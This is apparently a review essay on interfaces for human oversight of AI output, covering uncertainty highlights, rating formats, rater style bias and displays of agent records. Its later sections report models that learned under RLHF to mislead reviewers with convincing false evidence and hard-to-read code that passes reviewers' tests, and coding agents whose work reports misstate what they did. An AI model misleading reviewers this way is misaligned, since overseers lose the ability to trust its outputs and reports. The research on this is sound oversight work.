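In a 2026 experiment, Villavicencio and colleagues found almost the opposite effect for highlighting. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. Four of the answers were correct. Participants saw no uncertainty information, a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or a heatmap that shaded each word by its token probability.

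| Display | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 48.3% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 44.9% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 48.1% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 42.7% |

(The right-hand column is 100% minus the rate at which people agreed with wrong answers. A table in the paper has slightly different values, including 52.8% in the first row.)

People agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time when they saw shaded words, significantly more than the 67.4% without any display. This increase did not clearly depend on whether the AI was right, and no display improved overall accuracy. The same kind of highlighting made people more cautious in Bo's experiment, possibly because they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice and couldn't easily look the answer up. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

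The diagram of reasoning steps reduced outside checking. Participants clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and also searched the web less, but their accuracy barely changed. The researchers suggest that people used the scores to judge reliability instead of checking. If so, they replaced outside evidence with the model's assessment of its own output.

### Confident errors without a mark

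The most worrying failure of these displays occurs when the AI makes an error with high confidence. The error appears in green, or without a highlight, and a reviewer may check it less carefully than if there were no display. Several programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues that they took a lack of highlights as a sign that the code was correct. Highlights also can't mark omissions. In the task with the stray "0", deleting it made the code pass the tests, but the code still failed on a special case that needed an extra line.

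Suppose highlights raise the share of marked faults that reviewers find by *m* points, and lower the share of unmarked faults they find by *d* points. If a share *u* of all faults is unmarked, reviewers gain (1 − *u*) × *m* and lose *u* × *d*. Highlighting does more harm than good when

$$u > \frac{m}{m+d}$$

If reviewers find 50% of faults without highlights, and with highlights find 75% of the marked faults and 35% of the unmarked ones, then *m* is 25, *d* is 15, and the break-even point is 25/40, or 62.5%.

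| Faults unmarked, of 100 | Marked faults found | Unmarked faults found | Total found | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 7 | 67 | 50 |
| 40 | 45 | 14 | 59 | 50 |
| 62.5 | 28 | 22 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 15 | 28 | 43 | 50 |

If reviewers nearly stopped checking unmarked text and found only 10% of the faults there, the break-even point would fall to 38%. It also falls for skilled reviewers, who have less to gain from marking. If they find 80% of faults without marking, but with it find 90% of the marked faults and 65% of the unmarked ones, the break-even point is 40%.

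The DeepMind fact-checker gives some idea of a realistic *u*, since about 53% of its errors were outside the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence. If a screen highlighted only those 280, reviewers would find about 4 more errors in every 100 under the first set of assumptions, but about 9 fewer if they found only 10% of unmarked errors. The result therefore depends heavily on *d*, which none of these experiments was designed to measure.

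The available evidence doesn't show a large drop in how well people check output that isn't marked as uncertain. In the hedging experiment, when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants were right 43.6% of the time in the first-person group and 32.8% in the impersonal group, compared with 33.0% where the AI never hedged. In the code experiment, the published averages imply that the edit-based highlights covered about 23% of tokens. Programmers left about 87% of the other tokens unchanged, with or without highlights. The code result is weak evidence because most of those tokens contained no error.

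Neither experiment gave people much chance to learn that unmarked items are usually fine. Kim and colleagues used eight questions, and half of the unhedged answers were wrong. A reviewer who has seen a thousand unmarked outputs and found no errors might well stop looking. Marking a passage green is probably riskier than leaving it unmarked, because green explicitly labels the passage as safe. In Steyvers's second experiment, "I am sure" made readers clearly more confident than "I am somewhat sure", whatever the model's real confidence.

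Defenders of highlighting can reply that reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so they should look where errors are most frequent. Suppose 1,000 passages contain 50 faults. The software marks 100 passages, which contain 30 of the faults, and a reviewer has time to check 200 passages thoroughly. If they pick passages at random, they find about 10 faults. If they check all the marked passages and 100 of the others, they find about 32. Compared with random checking, they miss about two more unmarked faults but find about 24 more marked ones.

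Some evidence supports this reply. The edit-based highlights directed programmers to the right tokens, and *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which highlighting by confidence helped people catch errors. But the benefit depends on how well the highlights identify faults. If the software had marked 100 passages at random, they would have contained about 5 faults, and the reviewer would have found 10 in total, the same as without highlights. The reply is also weaker where reviewers are supposed to check every item, as when they approve an agent's riskiest actions.

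Reviewers can limit the damage by spending part of their time on randomly chosen unmarked passages, which also lets them estimate how many faults the software misses. In this example, they would find only about two faults in 100 such checks, so they would need many batches for a reliable estimate.

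## Comparing outputs side by side or one at a time

A second answer to the same question can sometimes show a reviewer what the first one leaves out, which highlights can't do. Suppose two AI systems summarise the same safety report. Summary A covers four of its nine findings in tidy bullet points, and summary B covers eight in a clumsy block of text. A rater who sees only A may well give it a high score, because nothing on the screen shows that five findings are missing. If the rater also sees B, they will probably notice that it covers twice as many findings.

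Raters can judge outputs in four common formats:

| Format | What the rater does | What it makes easy to see | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Rates one output, for example from 1 to 7 | Obvious flaws, such as a refusal to answer | Omissions |
| Choice | Picks the better of two outputs | Differences between the two | Faults that both share |
| Ranking | Puts several outputs in order | The best and worst of a batch | Small errors, because there is more to read |
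| Separate criteria | Answers one question about accuracy, another about relevance, and so on | Faults that an overall score would bury | Faults that no question covers |

The formats can be combined. A rater might see two outputs together but score each one separately, or rank four outputs, which gives six pairwise comparisons.

### Why a second option changes the verdict

The classic experiment on this had nothing to do with AI. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, and others saw only one. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays, gives the average offers:

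| | Seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Most students had no idea whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary, but they all knew that a torn cover was bad. Students who saw only one dictionary therefore had to judge it by its condition, while those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries.

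The reversal was highly significant, but the preference for the like-new dictionary among students who saw only one was not (p = .1). In a second experiment, people offered salaries to two candidates for a programming job. One had high grades, and the other had written many more programs in the language the job required. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that people who saw only one candidate offered an average of $32,700 to the one with high grades and $26,800 to the experienced one, a clear difference. People who saw both offered the experienced candidate more, $33,200 compared with $31,200, but that difference could have been chance.

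People who see options one at a time can even value the worse option more highly. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets together. Similarly, a rater who scores answers one at a time might give a thorough answer with a few visible slips a lower score than a short answer that leaves out half of what the user needed.

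Reference information can also make a feature easier to evaluate, even without a second output. Hsee and colleagues use the example of a business school applicant with a test score of 610, which means little to someone who knows nothing about the test. If the evaluator knows the average is 600, the score looks good, and if they also know the best and worst possible scores, they can judge how good. A review screen could provide a similar reference point by noting that summaries of similar reports usually cover seven or eight of nine findings. This might help a reviewer who has to approve a single output.

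### Reducing a bias by comparison

The dictionary experiment shows that comparison changes preferences, but not that it makes them more accurate. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) used a task with a measurable result. Acting as employers, 554 American students each chose a worker for a maths task or a word-search puzzle and earned $1 for each correct answer the worker gave in a second round.

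Employers knew each candidate's sex and first-round score. They could hire a candidate or take a random worker from a pool whose average score was 10. Some employers saw one candidate, who had scored 9 or 10. Others saw a man and a woman together, one who had scored 9 and one who had scored 10. First-round scores predicted second-round scores well, while sex did not. In the maths task, men averaged 10.6 in the second round and women 10.0, a difference that could easily be chance.

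Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the 2016 version of *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* reports that employers who saw only one candidate favoured men for the maths task and women for the word task. For maths, they preferred lower-scoring men to higher-scoring women. When employers saw a man and a woman together, the gender gap disappeared and they preferred the higher scorer.

This is good evidence that comparison can weaken a stereotype, but the employers had a score measuring each candidate's maths ability, and one candidate in every pair scored higher. Reviewers of AI outputs have no such score, and if they had a reliable one for accuracy, they would have little need to compare the outputs.

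### When comparison favours the wrong feature

Viewing outputs side by side helps reviewers most with features that are hard to judge in isolation but easy to compare, like the number of entries in a dictionary, whereas accuracy is often hard to judge even side by side.

| Feature of an answer | Seen alone | Seen next to another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Messy formatting | Easy to judge | Easy to judge |
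| Length | Hard to judge | Easy to judge |
| Missing points | Hard to judge | Easier, if the other answer includes them |
| A false statement in one answer | Hard to judge | The disagreement may stand out, but not which answer is right |
| A false statement in both answers | Hard to judge | Still hard, and the agreement may look like confirmation |

Length is a useful clue when the longer answer covers more of the question, but padding also makes an answer longer, and a rater has to read closely to tell the difference. Comparing answers side by side can therefore shift a rater's attention from layout to length, which is also superficial, without leading the rater to check accuracy.

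Raters may also exaggerate differences that hardly matter to users. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often choose between options side by side but then experience only the one they chose. Similarly, raters of many AI systems see two answers, while users see one. According to FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, a 2021 replication had mixed results. People who compared options overestimated differences in quantity, such as how much happier they would be to sell 160 books instead of 80, but not differences in kind. If the same applies to AI text, raters would be more likely to overvalue an extra 200 words than a different approach to the question.

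Another problem is that a forced choice always produces a winner. Suppose 30% of outputs are faulty and faults occur independently. Then both outputs are faulty in 9% of pairs, and exactly one is faulty in 42%. A rater who always spots the faulty one would reduce the share of faulty winners from 30% to 9%. But if the faulty outputs sound more confident and the rater picks them in 60% of the mixed pairs, the share rises:

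$$0.09 + 0.60 \times 0.42 \approx 34\%$$

That is worse than picking at random. Two answers from one model are also likely to share faults, so more than 9% of pairs have no good option. A "both unacceptable" button would let raters record the shared faults they notice.

More options don't necessarily help either, as Shi and colleagues found with their lists of three candidate answers.

### How often scores and choices disagree

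Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores and pairwise choices for the same answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. People scored each answer from 1 to 7. Separately, people saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers then checked, for 500 pairs, whether people had chosen the answer with the higher score.

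| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues accurately describe this as disagreement in about 60% of cases, but it is less alarming than it sounds because most of the disagreement involves ties. Ties are common on a seven-point scale because two decent answers can both get a 6, even if a rater who saw them together would prefer one.

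Ordinary disagreement between raters may also explain much of the result. Bansal's team measured how much people agreed when they all used pairwise choices, counting a tie against a winner as half a match. A fourth rater agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Counted the same way, agreement between scores and choices was 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so changing the format seems to have caused about as much disagreement as changing the rater. The comparison is rough because the two figures may combine different numbers of raters, but it suggests that the format affected single verdicts less than the 60% implies.

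The format had a clearer effect when the team compared AI systems. They trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and another on its pairwise choices. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model.

| Reward model trained on | Gain in win rate, judged by choices | Gain in win rate, judged by scores |
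|---|---|---|
| Choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

The gains are relative to Alpaca answers that no reward model had selected. The system trained on choices gained twice as much as the system trained on scores when evaluators chose between answers, but its lead disappeared when they scored each answer. A developer who uses one format for both training and testing may therefore overestimate how much the system has improved.

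It isn't clear which qualities each format favours. According to the paper's abstract, people gave dense answers higher scores but preferred accurate ones when they chose between two. But in one of the paper's examples, people chose the dense answer from the pair and marked it down when they scored it.

People also showed no sign of preferring longer answers. The answers they chose were about as long as those they rejected. This may be because Alpaca's answers were limited to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words), which left little room for padding.

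### How confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that raters preferred longer answers, up to the point where the text became repetitive. In their main experiment, they instructed several language models to answer in a cautious tone, an authoritative tone or their normal one. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

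| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers rated the authoritative answers the most accurate, and their ranking of the three tones was the reverse of the researchers'. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so the differences within the right-hand column could be chance. They also knew what they were testing, which could have biased their checks. But the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance, and it is hard to see how bias could explain most of it.

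These crowdworkers had a separate question about factual accuracy and instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, so a separate question is not enough to make people find errors. The crowdworkers may not have had time to look much up. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

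Judgments on separate criteria also influence one another. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. Raters marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, even though the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question. They seem to have formed a poor overall impression and then assumed the facts were bad too. Raters can likewise assume that the facts in a confident, well-written answer are right.

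Separate questions still have some value. When raters gave only an overall score, refusals to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters who first checked the answers for specific errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors. The questions seem to have made raters give more weight to the errors they noticed.

### Changing the screen

A designer can reduce the influence of style by changing what raters see. The simplest change is to show the two answers in random order. If some raters tend to favour the answer on the left, random order keeps that tendency from helping one system more than the other across many comparisons. It doesn't make any single choice more accurate, so it doesn't help a reviewer whose choice takes effect immediately.

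Software can make formatting uniform by removing bold text, bullet points and headings from both answers, so that a rater can't prefer the one with the better layout. This is reasonable if the purpose is to compare accuracy, but it discards useful information if layout is part of what users want. Differences in length and tone also remain. Another model could rewrite both answers in a neutral tone, but it might introduce or correct errors, and the rater would then be judging text that neither system had written.

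Marking factual differences between two answers could help raters check accuracy more directly. Suppose one answer dates a treaty to 1887 and the other to 1889. Software could mark the two dates and ignore differences in wording, so the rater would know what to look up. Evaluability research suggests this should help, since the rater no longer has to find the disagreement in two long texts. But the software can't mark an error that both answers contain, and raters may check the unmarked parts less carefully, as with uncertainty highlights.

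A separate question about accuracy probably works best with such a display. Hosking's crowdworkers were asked the question but had no help finding errors. In the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, quoted evidence helped raters who had less practice. An interface could combine the two by asking about one disputed claim and showing the relevant passage beside it.

### Correcting the data afterwards

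A developer can also leave the screen alone and adjust for style in the analysis. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each AI system a strength θ and predicts how often it will win a comparison. The reward models that Bansal and colleagues trained on choices use the same formula to score individual answers. With a term for style, it becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta\,(s_A - s_B))$$

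Here *s* is a measurable feature of style, such as length, and *β* is how strongly raters respond to it. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. An input of 0 gives 50%, and larger inputs give probabilities closer to 100%.

Suppose system A usually writes longer answers than system B. When A's answer is 200 words longer, A wins 65% of the time. When the two answers are equally long, it wins 53% of the time. The formula works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses:

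$$\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62 \qquad \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} \approx 0.12$$

At equal length, the style term is zero, so A's real lead is θ_A − θ_B = 0.12. The extra 200 words add 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50, so *β* is 0.25 per hundred words. Under the formula, if A's answer were 200 words shorter than B's, the total would be 0.12 − 0.50 = −0.38, and A would win 41% of the time.

If A's answer is 200 words longer in nine out of ten comparisons and equally long in the tenth, its raw win rate is about 64%. Correcting for length lowers the rate to 53%, so length accounts for most of A's apparent lead.

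This correction takes little effort, and a developer can apply it to ratings collected years ago. But *β* includes the effect of everything that correlates with length, including useful content. If A's extra 200 words answered a question that B left unanswered, the correction would remove a real advantage. The correction also requires the difference in length to vary between comparisons. If A's outputs were always 200 words longer than B's, these data alone couldn't separate A's strength from the effect of length.

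More seriously, the correction can't account for errors that raters miss. Suppose a quarter of A's answers contain a false statement and no rater notices. The raters would have made the same choices if those statements had been true. The formula uses only the choices and the answers' lengths, so it gives A the same strength in both cases. Adding terms for tone, formatting or vocabulary doesn't help, because those would also be the same.

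In Hosking's study, for example, a term for assertiveness could remove the bonus that raters gave to authoritative answers. But the raters missed most of the factual errors in those answers, so the ratings don't reflect the errors they missed. A developer could pay experts to check a sample and then adjust the average rating for each tone. That would add information from outside the ratings, but it still wouldn't identify which of the unchecked answers were wrong.

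When style has influenced raters, correcting the data gives a fairer comparison of systems. Changing the screen can help raters notice errors they would otherwise miss, and only this remedy can help a reviewer who must accept or reject an output now.

### What changes when ratings train the model

The mix of errors, assumed fixed so far, changes when developers use ratings to decide which outputs to keep or to train the next model. Suppose 1,000 outputs include 100 faulty ones, and reviewers catch 80% of the 50 with easily spotted faults but only 10% of the 50 with well-hidden faults. After each round of review, the developer discards the rejected outputs.

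| | Easy faults left | Hidden faults left | Share of remaining faults the next review would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 50 | 50 | 45% |
| After one round | 10 | 45 | 23% |
| After two rounds | 2 | 40.5 | 13% |

There are fewer faults than before, but most of those left are the kind reviewers miss. A display that performed well on the original outputs would look much weaker on the remaining outputs, even though the reviewers have not got worse.

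Training can do more harm than this kind of filtering. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. It doesn't discourage hidden faults that earn the same reward as correct work, and it may make them more common if they help an answer look convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that are now well out of date. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was right, or ten minutes for a program. For question answering, the team tried one reward model trained on human judgments of similar answers and another trained on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train on, so they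 rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked code in a pilot.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*W* fell by between 18 and 24 points. Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved more of their outputs. Reviewers used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so laziness does not explain the higher approval.

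The trained models learned to get past the checks people relied on. When they answered questions wrongly, they gave more consistent arguments and more convincing false evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so people tested them instead of following the logic, and the programs often passed every test people wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed all of the reviewer's own tests.

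When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct outputs instead, the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed training signal caused the problem, rather than training in general. The experiment is a limited test of interfaces, though, because people had very little time to check passages of around 5,000 tokens and only judged whether outputs were right or wrong. Wen's team didn't test whether pairwise choices, separate criteria or quoted evidence would have led people to approve fewer wrong outputs.

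*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to AI agents that do AI safety research. Much of this work has no clear test of success. Researchers have to judge, for example, whether they can learn anything about a more advanced model from an honesty test on a current one. The AISI team argues that people make systematic mistakes in such judgments, so agents trained for human approval would tend to make the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

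Some of these errors may also differ from the ones humans make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested what the researchers were looking for. A reviewer might not think to check the file name because a human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that better interfaces could improve human judgment, for instance by requiring agents to point out the important decisions in their work. They expect this to be insufficient because human judgment is fundamentally limited. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and it applies to tasks where nobody can easily check the answer. Training doesn't have to favour hidden errors when a developer can measure success without asking for approval. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*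 (2026) studied ten problems of this kind, measurable with public benchmarks or automated audits. Its discussion cites Bowkis and colleagues and cautions that the results may not carry over to research that is harder to supervise.

The selection argument also applies to any improvement in the interface. If a new display reveals wrong dates, training on the resulting ratings should reduce wrong dates, but most of the faults that remain will be ones the display doesn't reveal. A developer can't measure those faults by asking the same reviewers to use the same screen again. They would need experts to check a separate sample of outputs by other means and with much more time, and they would have to keep the results out of training. Otherwise the model could learn to pass that check too.

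## Displaying what an AI agent did

An agent can reach a wrong answer through one bad step among hundreds, and the answer may show no sign of it. To find the bad step, a reviewer has to look at the record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied such records in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each record contains a plan, a line of text for every action, a summary of each group of actions, screenshots and a final answer.

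A full record of an agent's actions is slow to read. If the agent takes 200 actions and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, the review takes over half an hour, perhaps longer than doing the task by hand. A summary takes a minute to read, but it may omit or misreport the step that went wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes recurring discrepancies between coding agents' reports of their work and the records of what they did.

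### Small errors in a full record

In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin's three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI's existing display. They ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser or try again. In completed attempts, person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 answers to a question about aquarium tickets. The pizza error occurred when the participant believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart, which held only two.

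The aquarium question asked how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits a year. Let *A* be the adult ticket price, *Y* the price for the older child, *T* the price for the younger one (possibly zero) and *P* the total cost of the passes. Then

$$\text{saving} = 4 \times (2A + Y + T) - P$$

The arithmetic is easy, but it multiplies any mistake in the prices. If the agent's figure for *Y* is $5 too high, the calculated saving is $20 too high. If the agent overlooks a $5 discount on adult tickets, the saving is off by $40.

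The most common fault involved *Y*. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer.

The agent had also made choices that the question left open. Ticket prices varied by day, so four visits had no single price. Three participants noticed this but wanted different fixes: the average, highest or weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay less. Only two participants found out, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The agent then failed to get resident prices for either of them.

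The agent consistently made the opposite assumption about the user for a children's museum in the same city. This was apparently because the museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim residency.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues scored generously and accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so none of the ten wrong answers was wrong only because a real family might live in Washington. Since everyone used the same display, the study can't show how many of the errors a better one would have prevented. Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or checked the record only if the answer seemed odd. One noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

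### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three summaries of each record by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a cited summary, a short text that explained the answer and linked to screenshots. The third listed requirements that the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and assumptions that the agent had made. Participants could always open the full record as well.

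Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

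The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23. Even if all the judgments were independent, a gap of six between the best and worst displays could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = .14). Each display also had its own tasks, so the tasks shown with the list may have had errors that were easier to find.

The list's higher score may be partly due to extra reading. People spent almost twice as long on wrong answers with the list as with the cited summary. They also went back to the full record eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. Some found the list hard to relate to what the agent had done.

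On average, participants liked the list best, the cited summary slightly less, and the full record least. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full record first.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

The third study tested one new display that combined the full record with a list of requirements and assumptions. Clicking an item led to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, so that "not found" no longer looked the same as "contradicted". Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the existing one, under a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

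| | Existing display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when participants found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* of −0.65 means the average time fell by about two thirds of a standard deviation, here 41 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, the average time with the new display would be shorter than about 74% of the times with the old one. The 0.18 for accuracy is small, with 37 correct judgments out of 48 instead of 35. The 0.85 for participants' confidence when they wrongly accepted an answer is large. Their average rating was over a point higher with the new display, and higher than about 80% of the ratings with the old one, again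 assuming a bell curve.

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants no longer rejecting right answers. The published averages imply that they rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one, which raised accuracy on right answers (*R*) from 92% to 100%. By the same averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so accuracy on wrong answers (*W*) stayed at 54%.

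Participants' confidence ratings also became less useful for telling wrong approvals from right ones. With the old display, the ratings averaged 3.6 when participants accepted a wrong answer and 5.0 when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, the averages were 4.8 for wrong answers and 4.7 for right ones.

With only 12 participants, these figures have wide margins of error. The true effect on accuracy could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. On standard assumptions, a study in which each person used both displays would need roughly 240 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18. The saving in time might also be zero. The margin of error for the effect on confidence just excludes zero, but the analysis compares 11 answers with 11 others and treats them as independent, even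 though they came from the same small group. Participants could also browse freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two displays.

The twelve participants worked in technology and had used agents before, but they still approved almost half of the wrong answers with the full record on the screen. This shows that the failure can happen, though a sample this small can't show how often it would happen elsewhere.

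### A sensible process with a wrong result

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." In the aquarium task, the steps were to open the website, find the ticket and pass prices, then multiply and subtract. A flowchart of these steps would look reasonable too, because each step is right and the mistake is in one of the numbers.

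Sensible-looking steps are weak evidence that an agent's run succeeded if they are almost as common in runs that fail. For example, if the steps look sensible in 95% of successful runs and 85% of failed ones, a reviewer who was 75% confident that a run succeeded should be only 77% confident after seeing sensible steps.

A list of the agent's assumptions can help reviewers find some errors without retracing the agent's steps. For example, a Seattle resident who reads "Assumes the family doesn't live in Washington" can see that the answer is wrong for them. The agent didn't know where they live, and the list shows that this affects the answer. Two participants in the second study found errors through the assumptions, and another valued the list because no other display showed what the agent had been unable to find.

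This explanation fits the comments, but none of the three studies tested assumptions separately from the rest of the list. A list can also reassure people for bad reasons. One participant in the third study accepted answers because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. The green ticks may have added to this reassurance. The researchers had copied them from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. An obvious next experiment would be to list assumptions without ticks.

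An automatically generated list will also omit any choice the agent didn't identify as one. Two participants suspected omissions when they saw few or no assumptions. Others wanted to know which sources the agent hadn't consulted, which a list of its actions wouldn't show.

Diagrams of steps can still help with other kinds of error. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared a model's plain step-by-step reasoning with interactive versions. People verified the reasoning most accurately with an interactive graph, and they were also better at identifying the step that contained the error. The error in that experiment was in the explanation people were reading, but in an agent's record it may be on a web page that the diagram shows only as a box marked "find prices".

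### Code that passes its checks

A passing test can reassure programmers in much the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

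Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task involved adding up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got in each task:

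| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. The biggest drop came before participants had any evidence to look at. A clearer display of test results could have helped in the five tasks where participants misread the evidence they had, but it would have done little in the 31 where they never examined a relevant risk. For those, Dissanayake and colleagues suggest a screen that lists the requirements the checks don't cover, but they didn't test any display. Their results also varied by defect, with participants fixing one in 8% of attempts and another in 75%.

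*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% of whom said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) than a human-written one. The survey did not measure how many errors they catch. The paper also describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written made no statistically supported difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. These results count against relying on an "AI-generated" badge and in favour of smaller changes.

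A better display can reduce reviewer error only if a person looks at it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing of the rest.

### Asking questions about the record

A designer can let reviewers ask questions about an agent's record instead of shortening it in advance. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research agent that saves its state after every query and keeps each version of its code. A second AI, the audit agent, searches this record and answers questions about it.

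The researchers took a paper based on one of the agent's projects and inserted errors that misrepresented its results. Eight reviewers had an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the saved record and the audit agent.

| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | With the record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

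This is by far the largest gain in error detection among these studies, but it comes from the study with the fewest participants. Only one group had the record, and that group also had an audit agent. The reviewers without the record couldn't look up what the agent under review had done, so much of the gain may come from new information rather than better presentation. A third group with the record but no audit agent would have separated the effect of the record from that of the audit agent.

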